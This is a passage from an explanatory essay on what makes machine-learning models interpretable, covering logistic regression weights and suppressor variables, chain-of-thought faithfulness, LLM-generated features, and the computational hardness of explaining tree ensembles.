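DARPA's invitation also describes a way to make a model explainable without changing it, which it calls model induction. A separate program experiments with the finished model and infers a simpler approximation of it. DARPA notes that this could work for almost any machine-learning application, so almost any model could be called explainable on this basis.

The bank could, for example, keep its 500 boosted trees and attach SHAP scores, which divide each prediction among the features. The loan officer would see how much the two delinquent lines added to an applicant's predicted risk, but not the thousands of tests in the trees. A paper might then call the boosted trees explainable, or even interpretable, because many researchers use the two words interchangeably. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation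 Methods*, treat them as equivalent so that their review does not miss papers over a difference in wording. That makes sense for a literature search, but in a results table it leaves readers unsure whether they could check the model itself or only a summary of its behavior.

Rudin gives an example of how the two can differ. COMPAS is a proprietary model that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS may use only facts that are correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. If so, the linear model could match the scores well and still be wrong about how COMPAS produces them. Rudin prefers to call such approximations "summaries of predictions".

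### How one paper rated its models

The study by Jo and colleagues is the published version of the work on fair trees discussed earlier for its "price of interpretability". The researchers rated models by their own judgment, as other authors do, but were unusually open about it. They built small decision trees that limit how differently a model treats groups defined by race, sex or age, and compared them with other models on three datasets covering repeat offending (COMPAS), income and German credit.

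They wanted a measure of interpretability that works across different types of model and needs no human participants. They therefore defined "decision complexity" as the minimum number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction. For a tree, they count every question and every leaf, so a full tree of depth d has a complexity of

2^(d+1) − 1

which is 15 at depth three. For a logistic regression, they count the features. Their neural network has one hidden layer of 100 units, so with F features it has 100 × F + 100 connections, or 700 for the six features in the COMPAS data. They also gave each type of model a rating for simulatability. The table shows five of the nine models they rated.

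| Model | Complexity, COMPAS | Complexity, income | Complexity, credit | Simulatability rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree, depth 3 | 15 | 15 | 15 | High |
| Logistic regression | 6 | 12 | 20 | Medium-High |
| Ordinary decision tree | 779 | 5,101 | 329 | Medium |
| Neural network | 700 | 1,300 | 2,100 | Low |
| Random forest | 59,126 | 273,861 | 17,956 | Low |

The ratings come from short arguments. Small trees get "High" because people can see the whole rule and trace a prediction through it. Logistic regression ranks lower because someone has to do the calculation and put the coefficients in context. Its rating is "Medium-High" in the table but "medium" in the accompanying text.

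The ratings don't always follow the complexity scores. The ordinary decision tree is more complex than the neural network on two of the three datasets, but gets a better rating. This is defensible for someone checking a single case. If the 779-node tree were evenly balanced, they would need to answer about nine questions, whereas the network would require them to follow all 700 connections. But if path length is what matters, decision complexity is a poor measure for trees, because it counts every node.

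The experiment by Slack and colleagues gives the top of the ranking some independent support, since participants worked through small trees more accurately than small regressions. It offers less support for the middle, because no participant had to follow a tree with hundreds of leaves.

Training choices also affected the ratings. Jo and colleagues trained every model except their own trees with the default settings of the software library scikit-learn, apart from a few stated exceptions. For the ordinary decision tree, they required at least three training cases in each leaf but set no limit on depth. The tree grew very large, and they marked it down because such trees tend to grow deep. A shallower tree would presumably have rated higher, so the "Medium" rating partly reflects the depth setting.

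They report that the best complex model was 4.2 percentage points more accurate, on average, than their trees at the same level of disparity between groups. The interpretable model is the paper's new contribution, and the complex models are there for comparison. If better tuning would have improved the complex models, the true gap is larger than 4.2 points. But it could also be smaller, because the search for the best tree of depth three hit its three-hour limit before finishing, and on the income data the researchers trained their trees on 2,700 of roughly 22,600 available records.

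### How often researchers test their claims on people

Nauta and colleagues collected 606 papers on explainable AI from twelve leading computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 312 introduced a new method, either an inherently interpretable model or a way to explain an existing one. Only 22% of the 312 included a user study, and 23% of those studies used experts in the relevant field, so about one method in twenty was tested with the kind of people who might rely on it. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable. Quantitative tests became somewhat more common over the period, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20%.

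A later review, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025), arrived at a far lower figure. The team worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large research database, and found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. In 253 of them, the title or abstract contained a phrase about human testing, such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Three people scored each of these papers. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 had tested a method on people. That is 54% of the 237 and 0.7% of the whole collection.

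The 0.7% is best read as a minimum. Suh and colleagues did not check the other 18,001 papers, and their search terms did not include the word "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" would have counted as untested. They argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%, but Nauta and colleagues found a rate about thirty times the 0.7%. The samples also differ. Nauta and colleagues looked only at new methods from leading conferences, while the Scopus search covered papers from every field. The true share for the wider literature probably lies between the two figures, both of which mean that most papers don't test their claims on people.

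Both reviews found authors who skipped an evaluation because their model was interpretable by design. This reasoning is circular if the paper claims that people can understand the model. Nauta and colleagues mention a proposal to hold such models to the same standards as post-hoc explanations.

Even when researchers involve people, the evidence varies in quality. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues accepted, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many of the studies asked participants little more than whether they found the result explainable. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations tend to make people feel they understand a model, but results were mixed when researchers measured understanding, for example by asking people to predict the model's output.

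Good tests can contradict what authors would assume. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people were more likely to correctly understand charts of feature importance than a display of the model's architecture, even though the architecture contained complete information about the model. *User-centric evaluation of explainability of AI with and for humans* (Nalepa, 2024) reports interviews with 39 people of varying expertise about a model that classifies mushrooms as edible or inedible. The interviews revealed limitations in common explanation methods.

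### Counting claims about written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. Authors may also call such a model interpretable because anyone can read the steps, but the steps may not match the computation that produced the answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimated how often papers rely on the assumption that the two match.

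They collected the 1,000 most recent papers, up to June 2025, that mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning in the abstract and had at least eight pages. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then read excerpts from each paper and assigned it to one of five levels. The lowest level is for papers that make no claim about interpretability, and the next is for those that mention it only as framing. The middle level is for papers that show the reasoning to people as an explanation but don't base anything else on it. At the top two levels, a paper's method or its safety argument depends on the reasoning being accurate. They told GPT-4o to separate the levels by identifying which of the paper's claims would become false if someone proved that the written steps do not reflect the model's computation.

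GPT-4o put 21.7% of the papers in the top two levels. To check this, the researchers classified 100 randomly chosen papers by hand without seeing its answers. The two sets of labels agreed to within one level 80% of the time. This is a lenient standard, because a one-level difference can decide whether a paper counts toward the 21.7%. In 10 of the 100 papers, GPT-4o chose one of the top two levels and the human annotator did not. If GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 papers in those levels, in line with its overall rate, the annotator agreed with only about 12 of them. Going by the annotator's labels, the true share could be closer to 12%, plus any papers that GPT-4o missed.

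The figures for high-stakes fields are more reliable because the researchers ran further automated and manual checks on them. In these fields, 14 of 35 medical papers and 14 of 37 papers on autonomous robots depended on the reasoning being accurate. The samples are small, but they suggest that this dependence is more common where mistakes could injure someone.

The question that separates the levels would also work for interpretable baselines: if nobody could follow the model that a paper calls interpretable, which of the paper's claims would be false? Probably very few claims in the essay study by Alvero and colleagues would be. In the paper by Jo and colleagues, the 4.2 points given up for interpretability would lose their meaning.

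### Why the baseline gets less attention

Jo and colleagues had a reason to work hard on their interpretable model because they were proposing it. In many papers, the new method is the complex model, and the interpretable one serves as the baseline. Improving the baseline would then make the main result look less impressive. It is easier to run the baseline on default settings, with the same inputs as the neural network. A user study would mean recruiting people to examine a model that the paper does not recommend.

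Comparing models on the same fixed dataset can remove one of the main benefits of a readable model, even though it sounds fair, because researchers can't use what they learn from the model to improve the data. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, with data that included free-text repair tickets and cable records from as far back as the 1890s. Because the researchers could interpret their results, they found mistakes in the data and in their own assumptions, corrected them and trained better models.

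Habits and status matter too. Rudin writes that researchers now learn deep learning but not interpretable methods, that standard software offers little support for interpretable methods, and that belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability discourages people from trying to build an interpretable model. Alvero and colleagues argue that computer science rewards whichever method leads the latest benchmark, and that scholars who use older methods risk having their work devalued regardless of the results. The incentives they describe are plausible, but these researchers want simpler methods to be used more, and neither paper measures how much effort authors put into their baselines.

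### When the convention is good enough

Researchers have good reasons not to run a user study for every baseline. Slack and colleagues needed 1,000 participants to compare three kinds of very small model. That is far more than a paper about fairness or college essays could justify for one row of a table. Nauta and colleagues also object that studies on crowdsourcing platforms often pay participants poorly and produce results that are hard to replicate, and that participants may prefer simple explanations that match their expectations over ones that describe the model accurately.

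A convention also saves readers effort, since they don't need a new experiment to believe that a person can follow a tree with four leaves. But Nauta and colleagues cite a rule from the researchers Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim that substitutes for human testing, such as counting a model's parts, work best once user studies have confirmed that people can interpret that class of model. Slack's experiment gives small trees some of that support, so it is reasonable to call Jo and colleagues' depth-three trees interpretable without another study. The experiment provides little evidence about their 779-node tree.

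## Linear and logistic models, and what their inputs mean

Jo and colleagues marked logistic regression down because readers need to do a calculation and consider context to interpret it. The calculation produces log-odds, which few people think in, and the context includes every other feature in the model. The inputs can also be a problem, because a person who can easily add up ten numbers may be unable to check where they came from.

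### Why a coefficient doesn't act on the probability

The weighted sum in a logistic regression, z, is in log-odds. The predicted probability is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

Raising a feature by one unit adds its weight, or coefficient, to z, which multiplies the odds by e^weight. In the bank's formula, each extra delinquent line adds 0.6 to z, so it multiplies any applicant's odds of default by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

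The effect on the probability p depends on the applicant's starting probability. A small change in z changes p by roughly that amount times p × (1 − p), a factor that is largest at 50% and shrinks toward zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. One more delinquent line raises an applicant at 50% to 65%, but an applicant at 5% only to 9%.

*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can mislead people. Alice and Bob both want to know how their risk will change if one feature rises by one unit. Both learn that the feature's coefficient is 1.61, which means a one-unit rise multiplies the odds by five. The table converts this into a change in risk for Alice, Bob and Carol, who is not in the original example.

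| Person | Risk before | Odds before | Odds × 5 | Risk after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.36 | +0.26 |
| Bob | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.63 | +0.38 |
| Carol | 0.90 | 9 | 45 | 0.98 | +0.08 |

If the model's users treat anyone at 0.5 or above as high-risk, Bob crosses the threshold and Alice does not. Neither could have known this from the coefficient without converting log-odds to probabilities. Generalised additive models for yes-or-no questions usually have the same problem. Their curves also add up in log-odds, so someone who reads a height of 1.61 off a curve may still not know how much it changes an applicant's risk.

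### A test on people who work with models

Dervovic and colleagues propose replacing the S-shaped conversion with three straight pieces: a flat line at 0, a slope, and a flat line at 1. The sloping part is

p = 1/2 + z ÷ 5.2

They prove that this slope minimizes the squared error between the straight pieces and the original curve. The bank would only need to divide each weight by 5.2, without retraining its model. A coefficient of 1.61 then adds 0.31 to the probability of anyone on the slope, so Alice goes from 0.10 to 0.41 and Bob from 0.25 to 0.56.

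To find out whether this helps, they surveyed 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their employer, JPMorgan. Forty-six replied, and the analysis covers the 36 who got through the training examples and answered more than 35% of the test scenarios. Each scenario showed the weights of two models with two features each, a logistic regression and its linearised version, labelled only as Model B and Model A. Participants saw an input and both outputs, then a change to one feature. They said whether each output would rise or fall, and whether it would move by about 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They could also answer that they didn't know.

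In one scenario, a feature with a weight of 0.301 in the logistic regression rises by 3.455. This adds 1.04 to the log-odds and raises the output from 0.088 to 0.21, a change of 0.13. In another scenario, the same increase raises the output by 0.17 from a starting value of 0.686. The linearised model has a weight of 0.058 on this feature, so its output rises by 0.058 × 3.455 = 0.20 in both scenarios.

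Participants judged the direction of the change slightly better with the linearised model, with a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 16 percentage points for the difference in success rates. A small gap makes sense, since the sign of the weight gives the direction in both models. The gap was larger for the size of the change, with an interval of 23 to 50 points. Participants most often answered "don't know" about the logistic regression, followed by wrong answers, and only a few got it right. One respondent found the logistic model easiest to reason about, 13 chose the linearised model, and the largest group chose neither.

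The participants work with AI professionally and the models had only two features, so the result counts against the idea that anyone can read a logistic regression. But it is better evidence about reading a model at a glance than about checking one carefully. Participants could use calculators but were advised to rely on intuition and not to spend long on each question. Someone who applied the formula would have got every size right. The size question also favors the linearised model, because it is about changes in probability. A question about how many times larger the odds become would have been easier to answer with the logistic regression. Still, most people who receive a risk score think in probabilities, so the question about probability is more useful.

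The sample was also small and came from a single firm, and the questions about the linearised model always came first. The survey did not test additive models with curves.

The linearised model differs slightly from the original, putting Alice at 0.41 after the change instead of 0.36. It also rounds any risk below about 7% down to 0 and any risk above about 93% up to 1. An applicant with a 1% chance of default and one with a 6% chance would both get a score of 0, though the second is six times as likely to default. On data from the lending platform Lending Club, about 80% of the predictions from two linearised additive models were exactly 0 or 1. Dervovic and colleagues found that linearising reduced accuracy very little, but they warn against it where differences among very high or very low risks matter.

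### Why a weight can have the wrong size or sign

A person who understands log-odds can still misread a weight, because each weight depends on which other features are in the model. Suppose the bank adds a column for accounts more than 30 days overdue, and for nearly every borrower this equals the number of delinquent lines. The old weight of 0.6 could now split into 0.3 and 0.3, or into 1.0 and −0.4. Both versions make almost the same predictions, so the data barely determine which one training produces. If it produces the second, a loan officer will read the −0.4 to mean that overdue accounts lower the risk of default.

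Lipton describes a similar case in an earlier essay for the website KDnuggets, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*. A doctor might expect a model of diabetes to put a positive weight on sugar intake and a negative weight on exercise. If the model also includes blood glucose, a much better predictor, the weight shifts to blood glucose. In a model with many features, a feature that should have a positive weight may even get a negative one.

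This makes it harder to find errors by reading weights. A doctor who sees a weight with an unexpected sign can't tell from the weights alone whether it is a real fault, like the reversed effects planted in the audit study described earlier, or a harmless side effect of a correlated feature.

Correlation can also give a large weight to a feature that does not predict the outcome on its own. Such a feature, called a suppressor, helps the model by cancelling out noise in another feature. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give the example of two channels in a brain recording. Channel 1 picks up the brain signal that the researchers want, mixed with the patient's heartbeat, and channel 2 picks up only the heartbeat. If the signal is 1 and the heartbeat is 3, the channels read 4 and 3, and subtracting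 channel 2 from channel 1 recovers the signal. The best linear model therefore has weights of 1 and −1. Someone who took the size of a weight as a measure of importance would conclude that the brain signal was equally present in both channels, and a surgeon who relied on such a conclusion could cut in the wrong place.

Their next example shows that a suppressor can get an even larger weight than the feature that carries the information. They simulate two groups of recordings, which differ by three units on average in feature x₁ and not at all in x₂. Within each group, x₁ has a variance of 1.02, x₂ has a variance of 0.15, and their covariance is −0.30, so x₂ tends to be high when noise has pushed x₁ down. The best linear classifier uses

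score = x₁ + 2x₂

| What the classifier uses | Correlation with the true group |
|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 0.83 |
| x₂ alone | 0.04 |
| x₁ + 2x₂ | 0.92 |

The feature that looks useless, x₂, gets twice the weight of x₁, and this improves the model. Logistic regression would arrive at the same ratio given enough data of this kind. The units explain part of the ratio, since x₂ varies much less than x₁. Rescaling both features to the same overall spread before fitting would make the weight on x₂ a little over two-fifths of the weight on x₁, which is still large for a feature that can't separate the groups on its own.

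Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the general formula. If c is the correlation between the noise in the two features, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of that noise, the weight on the suppressor relative to the weight on the informative feature is

w₂ ÷ w₁ = −c × s₁ ÷ s₂

The simulated data above have c = −0.77, s₁ = 1.01 and s₂ = 0.39, which gives 2. The suppressor gets no weight when the noise is uncorrelated, because c is then zero. If the noise is correlated, the suppressor's weight grows without limit as its spread shrinks toward zero.

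### Correcting for suppressors

Haufe and colleagues suggest converting the weights into an "activation pattern", which is safer to read. For a model with a single output, they compute the covariance between each feature and that output. For x₂ this is −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0, which is correct because x₂ has no relationship to the groups.

They tested the method on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels each, where they knew which channels contained the signal. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalizing large weights raised this to 0.76, and a penalty that pushes many weights to zero raised it to 0.65. After conversion, all three versions had correlations between 0.96 and 0.99. Sparse models, which Rudin recommends, therefore have fewer weights to read, but a remaining weight may still belong to a suppressor.

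The conversion needs the covariances of the features, so a customer who sees only the published weights can't do it. The converted numbers also can't replace the weights in the formula, so anyone who wants to calculate a prediction and also know which features relate to the outcome needs both sets of numbers. Another approach is to remove the correlations before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines several methods for doing this on a two-feature problem of this kind and finds that only partial regression removes the suppressor's influence.

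Post-hoc explanations don't solve the problem either. Wilming and colleagues worked out what popular explanation methods would report for their two-feature model, and most of the methods assigned some importance to the suppressor. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues list SHAP among these methods and say that additive models have the same weakness. They conclude that nobody can interpret even a simple model unambiguously without knowing how its training data arose.

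In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a model can predict the disease better by adjusting each patient's reading for what is normal at that age. Age then gets a negative weight, and a reader may conclude that older people are less likely to have the disease. Similarly, a bank auditor who finds a weight on age can't tell from the weight alone whether the model treats age as a sign of risk or uses it to correct another feature. Either way, two applicants who differ only in age get different scores, which may be all the auditor needs to know.

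*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes whether a feature influences the model's output from whether it is related to the outcome in the world. A weight is a reasonably good guide to the first, but people go wrong when they use it to judge the second. A feature can also be useful without predicting the outcome alone. *cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that variables can carry information together that none of them carries separately. If a lamp is on only when exactly one of two switches is up, neither switch predicts anything by itself, but both are needed to predict whether the lamp is on. Similarly, dropping x₂ from the simulated recordings would make the classifier worse.

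### A readable last step on a language model's answers

So far, the inputs have been measurements that a person could look up. For linear models with heavily processed inputs, Lipton's essay asks whether the real choice is between simple models with unreadable features and unreadable models with simple features. Language models add a new version of this problem, because they can produce inputs with perfectly readable names by a process that nobody can follow. (Linear classifiers on a neural network's activations lack even the names.)

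Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, use Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ten yes-or-no questions about the cases in a dataset. Claude then answers the questions for every case, and a logistic regression learns a weight for each answer. In each of 15 rounds, the program shows Claude which cases the regression got wrong and which questions contributed little, and Claude proposes replacements. The program keeps a new set of questions only if it improves accuracy.

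One of the three datasets contains credit records from FICO. The question with the largest weight, 0.652, is whether an applicant's revolving debt burden is above 40. Other questions are whether the applicant has fewer than 15 satisfactory accounts and whether at least two banks report a high ratio of debt to credit limit. The final model was right 69% of the time on test data split evenly between the two classes. Claude was right 51% of the time when it classified the applicants directly.

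The researchers say that their method provides "fully auditable decision logic". This is true of the regression, since a loan officer can read the ten questions, see Claude's ten answers and add up the weights. But the officer can't follow how Claude arrived at an answer, and a wrong answer changes the sum. A weight of 0.652 nearly doubles the odds. If a "yes" on that question counts toward risk, as its wording suggests, a wrong "yes" would raise an applicant's predicted risk from 50% to 66%. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly calibrated language model "can corrupt otherwise transparent logic" and that its answers need separate validation. The 69% doesn't validate those answers, because it measures only the final classifications.

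In the credit example, the officer can check every answer without understanding Claude, because each question compares numbers in the applicant's record with fixed thresholds. The officer would first need to learn some odd terms, such as what the dataset counts as an "illegal trade". A few lines of code could also answer all ten questions, which would give the bank a model that is readable from start to finish. This isn't possible for the dataset of emotions in online comments, where one question is whether a comment contains a rhetorical question. A reader can disagree with Claude's answer but can't find the step where Claude went wrong.

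The researchers also credit the readable features with exposing a bias in Claude's direct classifications. Claude labeled 81% of the applicants in a balanced test set as at risk. Counting the labels would reveal such a bias in any model, interpretable or not.

Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, use an opaque model for much more of the work. Their system rates news websites as having low, medium or high credibility. The language model Llama 3.3 performs four separate tasks on each article from a site: checking the facts against Google search results, looking for propaganda, looking for political bias, and judging whether the headline is deceptive. The system adds up the resulting labels, giving recent articles more weight, and passes the totals to a five-level decision tree. Eldifrawi et al.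 chose a tree for its "inherent interpretability".

A reader can follow the tree in at most five questions, such as whether the share of factual articles is above some threshold, but would have to check the articles to verify that share. The dataset has 25,141 articles from 300 sites, or about 84 per site. Each article has four labels, so an average site's rating depends on about 335 labels. Llama writes a justification for every label, but the justification may not match how the model reached its answer, as Barez and colleagues argue about written reasoning in general. The researchers acknowledge that the fact-checking is also hard to repeat because search results change.

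Llama's labels correlated with the majority vote of three human annotators, from 0.82 for political bias to 0.96 for deceptive headlines, which is useful evidence that the labels are mostly sensible. But on an existing dataset of articles labeled for political bias, Llama was right only 64% of the time. Even if the labels are good on average, a particular site can still get a bad one.

The site act.tv had five articles in the dataset, one from 2025 and four from 2016. An article's weight is 1 divided by one more than its age in years relative to the site's newest article, so the 2025 article had a weight of 1 and the others 0.1 each. After the system scaled the weights to add up to 1, the 2025 article made up 71% of the total. Llama labeled that article factual when it should have been mixed, so the tree rated the site high instead of medium, even though it applied its rules correctly. Eldifrawi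 and colleagues could trace the mistake to a single label, which is an advantage over a system that gives only a rating, but they had to know the article's correct label to do so.

The tree's inputs are shares of articles, which hide how many articles were counted, even if every label is correct. The dataset contained one article from the Fox News site, which Llama found factual, neutral and unbiased, so the tree predicted high credibility, but the reference rating was low. One factual article out of one gives the tree the same input as a hundred out of a hundred, so a reader following the path through the tree could not tell that the prediction was based on a single article.

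## Single decision trees and large tree ensembles

The decision tree that rated news websites had only five levels, so its problems came from its inputs. When the inputs are facts that people can look up, such as those in a borrower's records, size is the main thing that makes a tree model hard to check.

Suppose the bank uses a tree that is four questions deep. To trace one refusal, a loan officer compares four numbers in the applicant's file with four thresholds and reads the prediction from the leaf. An auditor can read the whole tree, which has at most 16 leaves. With the 500 boosted trees described earlier, each six questions deep, the officer makes up to 3,000 comparisons and then adds 500 numbers. At six seconds per comparison, the comparisons take 24 seconds for the single tree and up to five hours for the ensemble. The officer could then confirm the sum but would still have no short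 reason for the refusal, because each leaf contributes only a small part of the total.

### Breiman's grades

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because he considered it "a Herculean task" to work out how 100 trees had produced a vote.

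The evidence for the trees' A+ for interpretability was an anecdote. In the late 1970s, Breiman studied why criminal cases took so long and showed a large decision tree to a group of Colorado judges. One split separated out cases from District N, where delays were longer. Breiman didn't comment on it but later heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." The judge had understood one split and connected it to something he already knew. That is an advantage of trees, but it doesn't show that anyone in the room could follow the whole tree.

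The prediction grades came from tests in which Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten datasets. The forests made fewer errors on all ten. The table shows five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Errors, single tree | Errors, random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Glass types | 30.4% | 22.0% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Letters | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

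Breiman thought that an F for interpretability mattered less than it seemed, because the goal was "not interpretability, but accurate information". One example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, with 19 facts about each. A random forest predicted who would die with an error rate of 12.3%, against 17.4% for logistic regression. To see which facts the forest relied on, Breiman scrambled the values of one fact at a time and measured how much the errors increased. Facts 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest that used either of them alone had an error rate of only 14.3%. The weights of the logistic regression pointed to facts 7 and 11 instead. A regression on those two was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than predicting that everyone survives (20.6%).

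So the forest, which nobody could follow, was the better model for learning which facts predict death. But a doctor who wanted to check its prediction for one patient would still have had to trace the votes of its trees.

### How ensembles came to be called interpretable

Researchers have since presented tree ensembles as the interpretable option. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) argue that boosted trees can be more interpretable than linear models. They simulated an outcome that depended only on a person's age and body mass index. As they made the effect of body mass index more curved, a logistic regression began to put weight on irrelevant features. They conclude that the boosted trees were preferable even where both models were equally accurate, because the trees' connection to the data was easier to interpret.

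This is a good argument about learning from data, since a model with the wrong shape can mislead people about the world. It is weaker when the goal is to check the model, because people can read the regression's weights on the irrelevant features but can't work out what 500 trees are doing by reading them. The experiment also compared only these two models. A generalised additive model could have fitted a curve for body mass that people could inspect.

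Other papers take the label "interpretable" for granted. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, describes random forests and boosted trees as known for being "accurate and interpretable", in the sense that people can tell which features the model used. It concedes in the same passage that showing the path through the tree doesn't help when there are many trees. In *Vectorized Dynamic Histograms for Sparse Oblique Forests* (2026), Lubonja, Wan and colleagues work on a technique that they say improves the accuracy of both kinds of ensemble "while maintaining interpretability". The technique replaces questions about one feature with questions about a weighted combination of several, which makes each question harder to read.

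Some practitioners use tree ensembles, a type of model that Breiman gave an F for interpretability, to explain other models. According to *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026), they train an ensemble to imitate a black box and then compute feature scores for the ensemble, which is easier than computing them for the original.

### Questions a computer can answer about a model

Even if nobody can follow 500 trees, a computer might be able to answer specific questions about them. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies how hard it is to compute those answers.

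An ensemble of three trees is enough to illustrate their questions. Each tree tests one condition: more than one delinquent line, a debt ratio above 35%, or more than two recent inquiries. Each condition the applicant meets counts as a vote for refusal, and the bank refuses the loan if there are at least two votes. The applicant from the earlier examples, with two delinquent lines, a ratio of 40% and three inquiries, gets all three votes.

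- *Is a given set of features sufficient?* A set is sufficient if fixing its values guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. The delinquent lines and the debt ratio are sufficient here, because they provide two votes.
- *What is the smallest sufficient set?* It has two features, since the other two trees could outvote any single one.
- *What is the smallest change that would flip the decision?* The applicant would have to change two features, because two votes would remain after one change.
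- *How many cases keep the same decision?* If only the delinquent lines are fixed, the other two answers can combine in four ways, and three of them lead to refusal. The share is 75%.
- *What are the Shapley values?* These divide the difference between this output and the average output among the features. To compute them, a program reveals the features one at a time in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the expected output. If a refusal counts as 1 and every answer is equally likely, the average output is 0.5. The three features play identical roles, so each gets a third of the remaining 0.5, or about 0.17.

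These answers are easy to find with three features. With 50 yes-or-no features, checking whether ten of them are sufficient could require trying about a trillion combinations of the other 40. Complexity theorists study whether there is a faster method. In the table, "fast" means a method exists whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

| Question | One tree | Tree ensemble | One linear model | Ensemble of linear models |
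|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | Fast | coNP-complete | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Smallest change | Fast | NP-complete | Fast | NP-complete |
| Share of cases | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| Shapley values | Fast | #P-hard | #P-complete | #P-hard |

For every entry other than "fast", no fast method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. They also believe that Σ₂ᵖ and #P contain harder problems than NP and coNP do.

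### Why combining models makes the questions hard

A computer can check whether a set of features is sufficient for a single tree's decision by following every path that agrees with those features' fixed values. The set is sufficient if all those paths lead to the same decision. The check takes no more steps than the tree has branches.

In an ensemble, the computer can't analyze each tree separately, because an applicant reaches one leaf in every tree and some combinations of leaves may have contradictory conditions. Three trees with 64 leaves each have 64³ = 262,144 combinations, which a computer can check quickly. Ten such trees have about 10¹⁸ combinations, and 500 have about 10⁹⁰³.

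This is why a small number of trees remains manageable. Bassan and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of trees, every question can be answered in polynomial time except finding the smallest sufficient set, which is already hard for one tree. These methods may still be slow, because the exponent in the running time can grow with the number of trees.

Making the trees smaller doesn't help if there are still many of them. A tree with three questions can vote for refusal when three particular facts are all true. Suppose 100 trees each do this with a different trio of facts, and another 99 trees always vote for refusal. The bank then refuses any applicant who matches at least one trio. Working out whether that means refusing every possible applicant is a standard hard problem in logic, and Bassan and colleagues build on an earlier proof that turns logical formulas into random forests.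 Trees with only one question are an exception. All the trees about debt ratio, for example, add up to a single curve, so the whole ensemble is a generalised additive model.

An ensemble of just two linear models is already hard to explain. Suppose one model votes to refuse a loan when an applicant's points total more than 1,000, the other votes to refuse when they total less than 1,000, and a tie counts as a refusal. Only an applicant with exactly 1,000 points gets the loan. To find out whether such an applicant could exist, a computer has to decide whether some combination of the point values adds up to exactly 1,000. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete and which Bassan and colleagues use in their proof. Its hard cases need numbers with many digits, so a computer can probably answer the question quickly if the bank rounds its weights to two decimal places.

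Some questions are hard to answer even for a single simple model, and whether a decision tree or a linear model is easier to explain depends on the question. Finding the smallest sufficient set of features is hard for a tree but easy for a linear model, because a computer can fix the linear model's features in order of how much they contribute. Shapley values are easy to compute for a tree and hard for a linear model, although Bassan and colleagues show that they are also fast to compute for a linear model if its weights are small whole numbers.

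### Fast answers and human understanding

Bassan and colleagues measure what they call computational interpretability, which they distinguish from human understanding. A tree with a million leaves does well on their measure because a computer can answer four of the five questions quickly, but no auditor could read the tree. They recommend using a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones, which could be bad advice for a human reader. In the bank's case, 500 trees with one question each reduce to three curves, while three trees 20 questions deep can have over three million leaves in total.

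The hardness results also describe the worst case as models grow, and a particular ensemble may be much easier to analyze. If the debt ratio is a whole percentage from 0 to 100 and the other two features are counts from 0 to 20, there are only 101 × 21 × 21 = 44,541 possible applicants. A computer can run them all through the bank's 500 trees and answer any of the five questions from the results. Researchers have also used solvers, programs designed for large logic and optimization problems, to answer some of these questions for tree ensembles.

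A loan officer can use a computed answer, such as "these two facts were enough for a refusal", to give an applicant a true and specific reason. But the officer has to trust the program, because checking the answer by hand would mean considering every possible value of the other features.

### What SHAP scores leave out

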